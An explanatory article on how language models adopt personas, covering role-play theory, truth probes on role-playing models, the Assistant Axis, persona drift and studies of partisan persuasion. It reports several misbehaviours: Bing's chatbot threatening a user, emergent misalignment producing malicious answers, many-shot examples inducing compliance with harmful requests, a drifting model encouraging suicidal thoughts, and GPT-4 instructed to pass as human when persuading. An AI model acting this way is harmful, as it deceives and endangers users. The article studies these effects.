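# How language models speak in other voices, and what this does to users' opinions

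## How one model can speak in many voices, and how opinion change is measured

Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text, using a very large collection of books, web pages, forum posts and other writing. The model can continue any text it is given, so the same model can write a speech in the manner of a dead president, an angry letter about taxes, both halves of a quarrel between neighbours, or a polite answer to a question about visas. A persona is a speaker with an identity, views and a manner that can be described. Role-play is when a model speaks as a persona because a prompt or a user asked it to. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also have a default persona, the assistant character, which answers unless someone asks for a different one.

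Researchers study these voices for two reasons. Some want to use them in place of people, as survey respondents or as practice customers for other software, and care how accurate the imitation is. Others want to know how the voices affect readers' opinions. Both groups need to understand where the voices come from, and the second also needs a way to tell whether the voice changed a reader's mind or the change would have happened anyway.

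### Predicting text that many people wrote

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, though for most purposes they can be thought of as words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. A program draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next in the training text. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

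*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that predicting text well requires modeling the speaker, even though nothing in the training procedure mentions speakers. For example, a sentence might begin by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, and general knowledge about root vegetables is little help in predicting the rest of the sentence. A plausible continuation depends on what else a person who believed it would be likely to believe. Documents in the training collection contradict one another on almost every subject, but a single document is mostly consistent because one person wrote it with one set of beliefs. Early clues about the author therefore help predict the rest of the document.

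In idealised form, the prediction is a weighted average over everyone who might be writing:

P(next word | text) = sum over speakers of P(next word | speaker, text) × P(speaker | text)

The upright bar means "given". The first factor on the right is the chance that a particular speaker would write this word next. The second is the speaker's weight, the probability that the text so far is theirs. Under Bayes' rule, the weight is how common the speaker is multiplied by how likely that speaker was to write the text so far, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, with an integral in place of the sum. Their "speaker" can include a person's emotions, beliefs and goals at the moment of writing.

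An invented example shows how the weights work. Suppose that all the letters a newspaper receives about the American tax on inherited estates come from equal numbers of opponents, who want Congress to abolish the tax, and supporters, who want to keep it. Opponents call it the "death tax" 45% of the time and supporters do so 5% of the time; otherwise, both call it the "estate tax". Each letter then says what Congress should do. Whichever name the writer used for the tax, the next word is "repeal" with probability 0.8 if the writer is an opponent and 0.1 if the writer is a supporter (who might be writing "repeal the exemptions").

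| Text so far | Weight on opponent | Weight on supporter | Probability of "repeal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name for the tax yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "On the death tax, Congress should" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| "On the estate tax, Congress should" | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

In the middle row, the weight on the opponent is 0.5 × 0.45 divided by (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05), which is 0.9. The probability of "repeal" is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. One phrase has changed the prediction a lot, although nobody told the model who was writing. The neutral phrase changes it less because plenty of opponents use that phrase too. If the program now draws "repeal" and adds it to the text, the weight on the opponent rises to about 0.99, and the rest of the letter will very probably read like an opponent's.

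Andreas tested whether trained networks behave like this, using an invented encyclopedia. One type of author believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the remaining authors believed everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single unidentified author, and trained a small network on them. Halfway through articles that were new to the network, a simple statistical readout of its internal state identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and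 forcing that unit to its highest or lowest value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

These were small networks and crude speakers, and larger models fit the formula less neatly. One of Andreas's examples is a GPT-3 passage that no coherent author would write, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but their mother always made it for them in childhood. The formula also describes ideal prediction, so it doesn't imply that a model stores a list of speakers with a weight for each. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which applies the same sum to modes of reasoning instead of speakers, states that the equation describes the target of training and makes no claim about the circuits a network learns.

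The formula explains one common disappointment with role-play. A prompt that asks for "a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio" leaves many possible people with weight above zero. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs of such a prompt may well produce people who disagree with each other, and that this is not an error, because the description never specified an individual. A long life story in the prompt narrows the possibilities far more than a few demographic traits can.

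### One actor, or many possible characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses this picture to describe chatbots. It starts with a simple chatbot that a builder can make from a base model by putting a hidden prompt before the conversation. The prompt is laid out like the script of a play, with a preamble that describes the parts, some sample dialogue, and a cue for the user to speak. The user types a line and the model continues the script. The most likely continuation is what a person who fitted the description would say, so the chatbot behaves like an actor in a role.

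The description is short, however, and as the conversation grows, everything the user types becomes part of the script and can extend or overwrite the original character. Users can therefore lead a chatbot into a role its designers never intended, sometimes without meaning to. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain the episodes in February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a user or threatened one. The training data contains many stories about rejected lovers and rogue computers, and when a conversation starts to resemble one of them, the model becomes more likely to continue it along the same lines.

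The actor comparison is imperfect because an actor has normally studied one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues therefore also compare the model to an improviser who keeps many possible characters open and drops those that no longer fit. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot told to think of an object need not settle on one. It can give consistent answers and then, at the end, name an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. The chatbot's voice stays open in the same way, because several speakers in the formula still have weight and each new word redistributes it.

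Regenerating the reply is a good test, but Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could easily pass it by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Many current chatbots write hidden reasoning before they answer, so the comparison fits them less exactly than the systems of 2023.

Shanahan and colleagues published the account in *Nature* that November. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his own work, Shanahan writes that the account draws heavily on "Simulators", a long 2022 blog post by a writer who uses the pseudonym Janus. The post's central distinction is between the simulator, which is the trained model together with the loop that draws words from it, and the simulacra, which are the characters that appear when someone runs it. On this view, a simulacrum can have opinions about the estate tax but the simulator has none, and a base model has no authentic voice hidden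 under its characters. The role-play account does not settle whether a model that speaks in a role also represents the role's claims internally as true.

### How training settles on an assistant, and how a prompt can replace it

The 2023 account was about base models, and it explicitly left open how well it would hold after further training. Almost everyone who talks to a chatbot talks to a model that has had a lot of post-training, the stages after pre-training that shape how a model answers. Developers give the model conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust the network to make replies they like more probable and replies they dislike less probable. The part aimed at traits, values and manner is called character training. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, its purpose is to create a stable persona underneath every conversation, and as of mid-2026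 there was little public research on it. Outsiders therefore know rather little about how the most widely used chatbots acquired their ways of speaking.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the role-play account to these models in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic. They claim that pre-training leaves the model with a range of possible assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative, and that post-training selects among them. Formally, the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about the assistant, much as "death tax" was evidence about the letter writer. If developers reward a reply to a question, the kinds of assistant that would have given that reply become more likely. This can have odd results. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions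 as though it were living in the nineteenth century, even giving the number of American states as 38.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", with the assistant character at one extreme and helpful, professional human types nearby. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, before any post-training, which suggests that developers select a character from existing material more than they build one from nothing. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant end made it respond as if it were not an AI assistant, and emotional conversations could cause a milder drift without any direct change to its activity. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may make their account look stronger than it is, since features carried over from pre-training could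 be easier for researchers to find and interpret. In a summary of its *persona selection model*, Anthropic adds that post-training might also give a model goals separate from those of any persona, and that the account may fit less well as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

After post-training, a model can still produce a range of characters, though it usually produces one of them. The text it is given can change which one. The most important such text is the system prompt, a set of instructions that whoever runs a chatbot gives it before the user's first message, and that the user usually does not see. A company can use it to rename the assistant, restrict it to questions about train tickets, or have it speak as a pirate or argue for a candidate. A user can do much the same by asking. When a prompt contains a long series of examples in which the assistant complies with harmful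 requests, the model may comply with the next one, because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this assistant is the kind that complies.

Researchers disagree about how far the replacement goes. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality in a model's output largely independent of the context, so that an assistant told to play a farmer produces an assistant's stereotyped idea of a farmer, with little variety. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on human conversations from five sources. For the base models, real people's next remarks were about as predictable as the models' own output. For the post-trained versions, the models' own output was highly predictable and the human remarks were much less so. This is good evidence that post-training pulls a model away from how people in general talk. It is weaker evidence about how readers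 respond, because a stereotyped farmer may still convince someone who isn't looking for a stereotype.

### Five ways a voice reaches a reader

A language model can present the same words to a reader in different voices. Most often it speaks as the assistant, and the reader knows that the answer comes from software. In an announced role, it speaks as a persona the reader asked for, such as Darwin or a sceptical economist, and the reader knows that neither is present. As a disguised human, it speaks through a persona that the reader takes for a real person, for instance a forum account with a name, a job and a story about its childhood. A model can also supply several speakers at once, as a panel of chatbots or a thread of accounts, so the reader has to weigh the apparent agreement of separate minds as well as the arguments. Finally, a model can write in the user's own voice, when it drafts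 or completes an email, an essay or a post that the user will sign. The reader is then also the supposed author, so there is no other speaker to distrust.

These conditions can combine. Covert persuasion is an attempt to change someone's view without telling them the aim, or who or what is speaking. A chatbot can do this without disguising itself, if it says it is an AI but doesn't disclose that its system prompt directs it to favour one side in an election. A forum account may instead be open about its aim but argue under an invented identity.

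### Measuring a change of opinion

Suppose people talk with a chatbot that argues for charging drivers to enter a city centre, and their support for the charge is higher afterwards. The rise alone is weak evidence that the chatbot changed their minds. News that week may have shifted everyone's opinion, some people answer differently when asked the same question twice, and those who chose to talk with the chatbot may already have been partly persuaded.

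Random assignment deals with these problems. A computer randomly places each person in either a treatment group, which gets the conversation, message or summary under study, or a control group, which does not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. The persuasive effect is the later difference between the groups' average opinions, which must therefore come from the assignment or from chance.

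Many studies ask for opinions on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). In a hypothetical study of 400 people, 200 in each group, both groups start with an average of 50. After the conversation, the treatment group averages 56 and the control group 52. The persuasive effect is 4 points rather than 6, because the control group rose by 2 without using the chatbot.

Average agreement can change by 4 points because everyone moved by 4 points or because one person in ten moved by 40. A 4-point change therefore doesn't mean that 4% of people changed sides, and the average doesn't show how many would vote differently. Other studies measure the share of people who, for example, intend to vote for a candidate. A percentage point in those studies is one person in every hundred, though it looks the same in a headline.

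To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions are spread around their average. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the 4-point effect is 4 ÷ 25, or 0.16 standard deviations. An effect of 0.24 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 would also be 0.16. The same 4-point effect would look larger among people who already held similar views. If their standard deviation were 10 points, it would be 0.4 standard deviations.

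The effect could also be due to chance. With 200 people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error around it is about 4.9 points either way, so the result is compatible with no effect. With 2,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points. An effect measured a minute after a conversation may not last, so the better studies include a follow-up. If the averages a month later are 54 and 52, half of the effect has lasted, provided that the people who came back for the second round resemble those who did not.

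What a study can show about opinion change depends on what its control group reads. If the group reads nothing about the charge, the comparison measures the combined effect of the voice, the arguments and the setting, so it cannot show that the conversation itself changed opinions. To isolate the effect of the voice, researchers have to give both groups the same arguments and vary only the supposed speaker. To isolate the effect of conversation, they can give the control group the same case as a fixed text.

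Even with a well-chosen control, studies of conversation face a difficulty of their own. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that the researcher assigns a condition, such as a chatbot with a certain system prompt, but the participant helps to write the conversation. They imagine a study of incivility in which a therapist and an internet troll are both assigned a rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms the exchange, while the troll answers with an insult and makes it worse. Random assignment still gives a sound estimate of the effect of being given a rude chatbot. Estimating the effect of a rude conversation requires further assumptions, because the people who had one differ from those who did not in ways that may also shape their opinions. The same problem arises when researchers find in their transcripts that, for example, chats with more facts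 moved people further. Unless the researchers also randomly assigned which chatbots were to use more facts, those chats may contain more facts because some kinds of people ask for them.

Where an experiment takes place also affects its results. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, usually for pay, assign them a message or a conversation, and question them about it. Nearly everyone pays some attention and the measurement is clean, but participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. A field experiment measures effects during people's ordinary activity, where they can scroll past, close the window or hear the other side from a friend. If only a quarter of the people assigned to a chatbot ever open it, an effect of 4 points among those who do becomes an average of 1 point across the whole group. The smaller number is often the one that matters for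 an election. Field experiments also raise a consent problem that paid surveys largely avoid, because people who know that somebody is testing a hidden voice on them will read it differently.

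## A model speaking as Darwin: what a role changes inside the model

When a language model plays Charles Darwin in 1882, it says it knows nothing about DNA. The role-play account explains this answer, since a Victorian naturalist would give it too, but doesn't explain what happens to the modern biology the model learned in training. The role may change only the model's words, or it may also change what the network internally treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to find out which by reading the model's internal activity while it was in character.

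The main test uses claims that Darwin would have accepted and that later science rejected, such as the claim that an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether fills space and carries light. A model playing Darwin will affirm this. If the role changes only the model's words, its internal activity should still look the way it does for other false statements.

### How a probe reads "true" from a network

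A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Some patterns in these numbers correlate with properties of the text. A probe is a small, separate statistical model that learns to predict one such property from the activations.

To build a truth probe, Sturgeon and colleagues took 800 true and 800 false statements from a collection that Marks and Tegmark published in 2024. They gave each statement to the language model and recorded the activations at its last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

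score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing weights that give true statements high scores and false ones low scores. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. If "Paris is the capital of France" produced activations of 1.5 and 0.5, its score would be 2.5 and the probability of "true" would be 0.92. If "Paris is the capital of Germany" produced 0.2 and 1.4, its score would be −1 and the probability 0.27. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a statement lies.

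Once the probe works on statements with known answers, researchers can apply it to the aether. Raw scores shift with the formatting of a conversation and differ between models, so Sturgeon and colleagues put many of their results on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

An average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. If a role made the model represent the aether as real, the score for the claim that the aether exists should rise from near 0 towards 1.

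### Fifteen characters, and four ways to produce them

Sturgeon and colleagues used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they had Claude, Anthropic's model, write 120 statements that are false today but that the character would have believed. They compared these with 120 falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected, such as, for Darwin, the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both sets are false, so truth can't explain a difference between their scores.

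The researchers produced the characters in four ways. The lightest was a system prompt describing the person, the period and the limits of the person's knowledge. The second put up to 32 biographical questions and answers before the conversation, without naming anyone. The third was fine-tuning, in which they changed the model's weights by training it further on 300 answers in character. The heaviest, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description over the model's own out-of-character answers, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and the researchers repeated the important ones on Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba.

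With a system prompt, Llama answered every question about its name, birthplace and occupation in character, and after fine-tuning it did so 98% of the time. When given biographical facts instead, it did so only about half the time, mostly for famous people.

Much less changed inside the network. Fine-tuning Llama to speak as a character raised the score of falsehoods from the character's era by 0.05 on the calibrated scale, to 0.43. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. In Qwen, the rise was 0.04.

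The team also tested behaviour by writing one of the era's false beliefs into the model's side of the conversation and replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned characters defended these false claims only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims. In one exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues reproduce, "Darwin" asserts that the aether exists. When challenged, he withdraws the claim without leaving the role, saying that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This is weaker evidence of hidden disbelief than it looks, because the instructions for Darwin describe him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, and a model that was playing him well would also have backed down.

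The roles did have some effect. On the uncalibrated scale, the gap in scores between falsehoods the character would have accepted and matched falsehoods the character would have rejected widened by 0.86 under a system prompt and by 0.93 after fine-tuning. It widened for all fifteen characters. Sturgeon and colleagues call this selective protection, because the role lowers the scores of the era's false beliefs less than those of other falsehoods.

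It is less clear how much of this depends on the particular character. In Llama, 32 facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, but 32 facts about the other characters produced 0.67, and encyclopedia facts that mentioned no person produced 0.33. These control figures also come from layer 30, and in the team's check the Llama probe did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 on statements in chat format. The figures of 0.86 and 0.93 come from layer 56, where the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time. The controls on Qwen gave a clearer result, with a gap of 1.18 for the right person's facts and no positive gap for anything else.

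### Models that do not back down

Sturgeon and colleagues compared the characters with models that show emergent misalignment. Researchers produce it by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice or code with security holes. The model then sometimes gives malicious answers on subjects that never appeared in the examples. After Llama was trained on bad medical advice, 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were malicious, up from none.

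The team wrote statements in a dozen categories, including denials of historical atrocities, praise for the people responsible, and harmless facts. They added a set of ordinary factual statements, some of them false. The denials and the praise rose furthest towards "true", while the ordinary falsehoods hardly moved.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise on the false-to-true scale | Defends the false claim when challenged | Reasons from the false claim later |
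|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned historical character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues describe the 0.12 in one place as a simple rise and in another as a rise relative to matched falsehoods, so it can be compared only loosely with the other two figures. Still, Open Character Training changed more inside the model than lighter methods did. Llama trained this way also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. A model trained this way to speak as Darwin may therefore be doing more than withholding what it has learned.

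The amount of training does not explain the contrast. When the team trained Llama on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace in character, as many as in the medical set, the model defended her era's mistakes 3% of the time, while the misaligned model defended its claims 46% of the time. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the original probe's direction and a newly trained probe's was 0.58 for the misaligned Llama and 0.97 for the fine-tuned characters. The team therefore trained a new probe for every fine-tuned model. The misaligned models' shift was larger with the original probe, so retraining did not create it.

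The comparison is also uneven because the characters were tested on outdated science and similar claims, and the misaligned models largely on moral and political ones. "Joseph Stalin was a great leader" is partly a value judgement, so it is unclear what a probe trained on plain facts measures there. The misaligned models also defended simple factual errors at high rates, although the probe detected almost no shift toward representing those errors as true. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the challenge test picks up a general rigidity in these models.

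*The persona selection model* explains emergent misalignment as a shift towards the kinds of assistant that would have given the answers in the training examples, here malicious or sarcastic ones. As with the archaic bird names, this shift doesn't require any change in the facts the model knows. The best support for this explanation comes from changing the training prompts. If the user in each example explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious, because supplying what someone asked for is weak evidence of the assistant's motives.

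Sturgeon and colleagues instead suggest that role-play selects a persona, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. The two views are compatible if training that causes emergent misalignment changes the default assistant, while role-play training only gives it a role to play. But if both processes merely select characters the model already has, it is puzzling that emergent misalignment turned the truth direction so much and role-play hardly at all.

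### What the probe leaves open about belief

A probe finds whatever separates the true sentences from the false ones in its training set. That may be truth, but true sentences also fit better with other text and are more likely to appear in it. If fine-tuning raised the score of the era's beliefs by 0.05, to 0.43, they scored about 0.38 before anyone asked the model to play a character, already well above an average falsehood. This gives some reason to worry that claims that sound like an old textbook score higher because they sound plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and use "belief" only as shorthand for what their probes and behavioural tests measure together.

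A second probe ruled out one alternative explanation, that the truth probe was simply picking up what the character would say. This second probe, trained to separate falsehoods a character would accept from those it would reject, was right 95% of the time, and its direction was almost completely unrelated to the truth direction. So the network carries information about what people of an era believed separately from whatever the truth probe picks up. A model would need roughly this separation to play Darwin without losing modern biology.

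The two kinds of test also agree somewhat. Fine-tuned characters defended statements about 7% of the time when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation is only 0.21, so a probe score is a poor guide to whether the model will defend any single claim.

The length of a conversation may also matter. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Representations of generic facts mostly stay the same, while those of facts the conversation is about can flip, which fits the idea that the conversation cues a role. The Darwin experiments tested single statements after a prompt or after training, so they cannot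 show that a role stays shallow through a long, absorbing conversation.

### Measuring where a character sits

The truth probe measures how a model represents a claim, while other researchers have measured how it represents the speaker. Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, are directions in a model's activations that each correspond to a single trait, such as flattery or malice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a program finds these directions. It starts from a plain-language description of the trait, collects activations from contrasting answers that do and do not show it, and subtracts one average from the other. Developers can monitor a model by checking how far its activations lie along the direction. They can also strengthen or suppress the trait without retraining by adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs.

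In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar subtraction to locate the default assistant among hundreds of other characters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each prompt gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the team discarded those that were not.

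For each role, they averaged the activations over every token of the remaining answers, usually at the middle layer. The result, a role vector, is a single list of numbers that stands for the character. They did the same with 1,200 answers to the same questions from the model in its ordinary manner, and then subtracted:

Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average of the role vectors

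To place a new reply on the axis, a researcher averages the model's activations across the reply, multiplies each average by the matching number in the axis, and adds up the products. A high total means the model is close to its usual persona.

This subtraction would produce some direction whatever the data looked like, so the team checked the result with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without using any information about which character is the assistant. In all three models they studied, including Llama 3.3 70B, this direction closely resembled the axis, and bards and ghosts lay towards the end opposite the default assistant. The characters therefore differ inside the network mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

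Some of that difference may be style, because a bard's answers contain different words from a consultant's, and averaging over whole answers mixes vocabulary with character. The main dimensions of difference between characters also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. A character's position on the axis doesn't directly measure truth either, and a model can move far towards the bards while the output of its truth probe changes little.

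### How a role wears off

Most tests of role-play use one question and one answer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the boastful hunter Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, through conversations of just over 100 rounds. The character description stayed in the system prompt throughout. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life. Others consisted of real users' everyday requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. At ten points spread across each conversation, the team added test questions to the transcript up to that point.

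The characters faded in both settings, and faster when users asked for help with tasks. To measure the decline, Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for groups of words that distinguished a character's answers from the same model's answers with no character assigned. "Magnificent" was typical of Gaston, and "As an AI" of the plain model. By the end of the conversations, the number of these distinguishing groups had fallen by 41% (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%), as the answers became more like the default assistant's. No conversation filled more than about three-quarters of a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the models had not run out of room.

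The change shows up in what the models will agree to do. Early on, a model playing Lestat answered a question about how to hurt someone, and after 102 rounds the same model refused. Larger models kept their characters better, though they also drifted out of them over time. Few users will see the full effect, because the conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The team also used another language model to grade many of the answers. Its grades for general helpfulness agreed only slightly with a human's, but the count of word patterns doesn't depend on those grades.

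Some conversations have the opposite effect and pull a model out of its default character. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept models near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature pulled them away. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama drifted turn by turn until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis reduced the problem. In both studies the character follows the conversation, and a hundred recipe requests look like a conversation with an assistant even if the system prompt describes a vampire.

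### An expert's voice and an expert's knowledge

Many people tell a chatbot that it is a tax expert or a world-class physicist in the hope of getting better answers. Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages this, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why you shouldn't ask chatbots to act like an expert*. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the practice on difficult academic questions and found that expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy. Assigning an expert role in the wrong field sometimes reduced accuracy, and assigning the role of a layperson, a young child or a toddler often reduced it.

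This lopsided result makes sense if a role mostly affects which parts of the model's knowledge appear in its replies. Playing a toddler can keep a correct answer out of the reply, much as playing Darwin keeps out DNA. But the model can't gain physics it never learned by playing a physicist, and the default assistant already tries to answer correctly. The models tested were older, including GPT-4o and o4-mini according to a reader's notes, *Basil et al 2025*, so newer systems might respond differently. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the report, thinks roles matter less now than when chatbots were new. The test covered only accuracy, and a role may still be useful for setting the tone or level of detail.

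An expert's voice is therefore no evidence of an expert's knowledge. A user who asks a model to speak as a cardiologist will get a cardiologist's vocabulary and confidence, but the medical facts will come from the same network that would have answered without the role. Asking the character whether it is sure is also a weak test of whether its claims are true. The fine-tuned historical characters failed to defend true claims about a third of the time, and the misaligned Llama defended false ones more than half the time.

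## Simulated Democrats and Republicans

A physician can check a chatbot that speaks as a cardiologist against medical knowledge. A chatbot that speaks as a Republican is harder to check because tens of millions of Republicans hold a range of views on deportations, and an accurate imitation has to reproduce that range.

Researchers looking for cheap survey respondents ran into this problem first. Others have since asked whether a model posing as a party supporter can change people's opinions. Accuracy may matter less for that, because a caricature can still be convincing.

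### Simulated survey respondents

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short first-person descriptions based on real survey respondents, with facts such as age, race and party. They then had the model answer as each person. Each description makes the model give more weight to speakers who fit it, as the phrase "death tax" did in the newspaper letters.

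A researcher gives a model a description of each person in a real survey, along with a question and its answer options, and records the option the model picks or the probability it gives to each. The answers form a simulated survey, which the researcher compares with the real one.

The simplest comparison is between averages, and it can hide a lot. Suppose that members of a party rate a proposal from 1 to 5, and that a model simulates the same number of members:

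| Answer | Real members | Simulated members |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly oppose | 10% | 0% |
| 2, oppose | 15% | 0% |
| 3, neither | 20% | 55% |
| 4, favour | 30% | 45% |
| 5, strongly favour | 25% | 0% |
| Average | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Standard deviation | 1.28 | 0.50 |

The real and simulated members have the same average answer, but 35% of the real members gave one of the two extreme answers and none of the simulated members did. Comparing averages misses this loss of variety within a group, which is called flattening. A stricter score, the earth mover's distance, detects it by measuring how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one column into the other. Here the distance is 0.70 of a step on the scale.

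A simulation can match real people's totals on every question and still misrepresent how their opinions go together. For example, people who favour gun control tend to favour carbon taxes, but a simulation could get both totals right while assigning the two opinions independently. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, measures this mismatch with two tables of how each pair of answers varies together, one for real people and one for simulated people. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the tables. A score of zero means that the simulated opinions are linked in the same way as the real ones.

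Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with American public opinion in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They found large mismatches, which remained when they prompted the models to answer as members of particular groups. Training on human ratings could also push a model towards a group's most common view, so that its answers as a Republican expressed one opinion instead of the range that Republicans hold.

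In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) compared simulated partisans with data from real people and found a similar pattern. The simulated partisans had roughly the right political lean, but they differed too little from others in their own party and reproduced ideological stereotypes.

Kang blames much of this on the habit of telling a post-trained assistant to play a voter. His own method starts by asking a base model an open question such as "Tell me about yourself" and collecting the life stories it writes. He then works out how well each story's narrator fits each person in a real survey:

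fit = P(first trait matches) × P(second trait matches) × … × P(last trait matches)

Suppose a survey respondent is a 50-year-old woman with a degree. If the narrator of one story is a woman with probability 0.9, in the right age group with probability 0.8 and a graduate with probability 0.5, the fit is their product, 0.36. One version of the method gives each respondent the best-fitting story, even if several respondents share it. Another finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total fit. The base model then reads the story and answers the survey as its narrator.

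Kang reports that these simulated people came closer to the answers in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a large survey of US adults, than those produced by earlier persona methods. The improvement extended to under-represented groups. However, a researcher still needs the real survey to find out how much error remains.

### GPT-4 writing as a party supporter

A campaign that wants to win over Republicans only needs a Republican voice that sounds convincing, even if it is inaccurate. Psychologists have found that people tend to be more easily persuaded by someone similar to themselves, and that a political argument can work better when it appeals to values the audience's party already holds. Influence campaigns have relied on the same idea. In 2016, the Russian-backed Internet Research Agency ran accounts that posed as liberal American voters to discourage liberals from supporting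 Hillary Clinton.

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a partisan role makes a model's messages more persuasive. In late 2023, they collected data from 4,955 Americans (2,501 Republicans and 2,454 Democrats). The team prepared messages for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. Each statement included the qualification "for the most part".

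GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote most of the messages. For some of them, it had instructions in its system prompt to use the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, even when the position ran against that party's usual view, and to avoid any cue that would reveal the party. It wrote other messages without a role. In both cases, it had instructions to try to pass for a human.

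Eight professional political consultants wrote the remaining messages. The team asked them to make each one as persuasive as they could in under 200 words. GPT-4's target length was 187 words, the average length of the consultants' messages. There were three messages for each combination of author, issue and side.

A computer assigned each participant to one type of author and one side, for or against, and the participant read one message on each issue. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about each issue, and the team turned the answers into a 100-point support score. A role "matched" if it had the same party as the reader.

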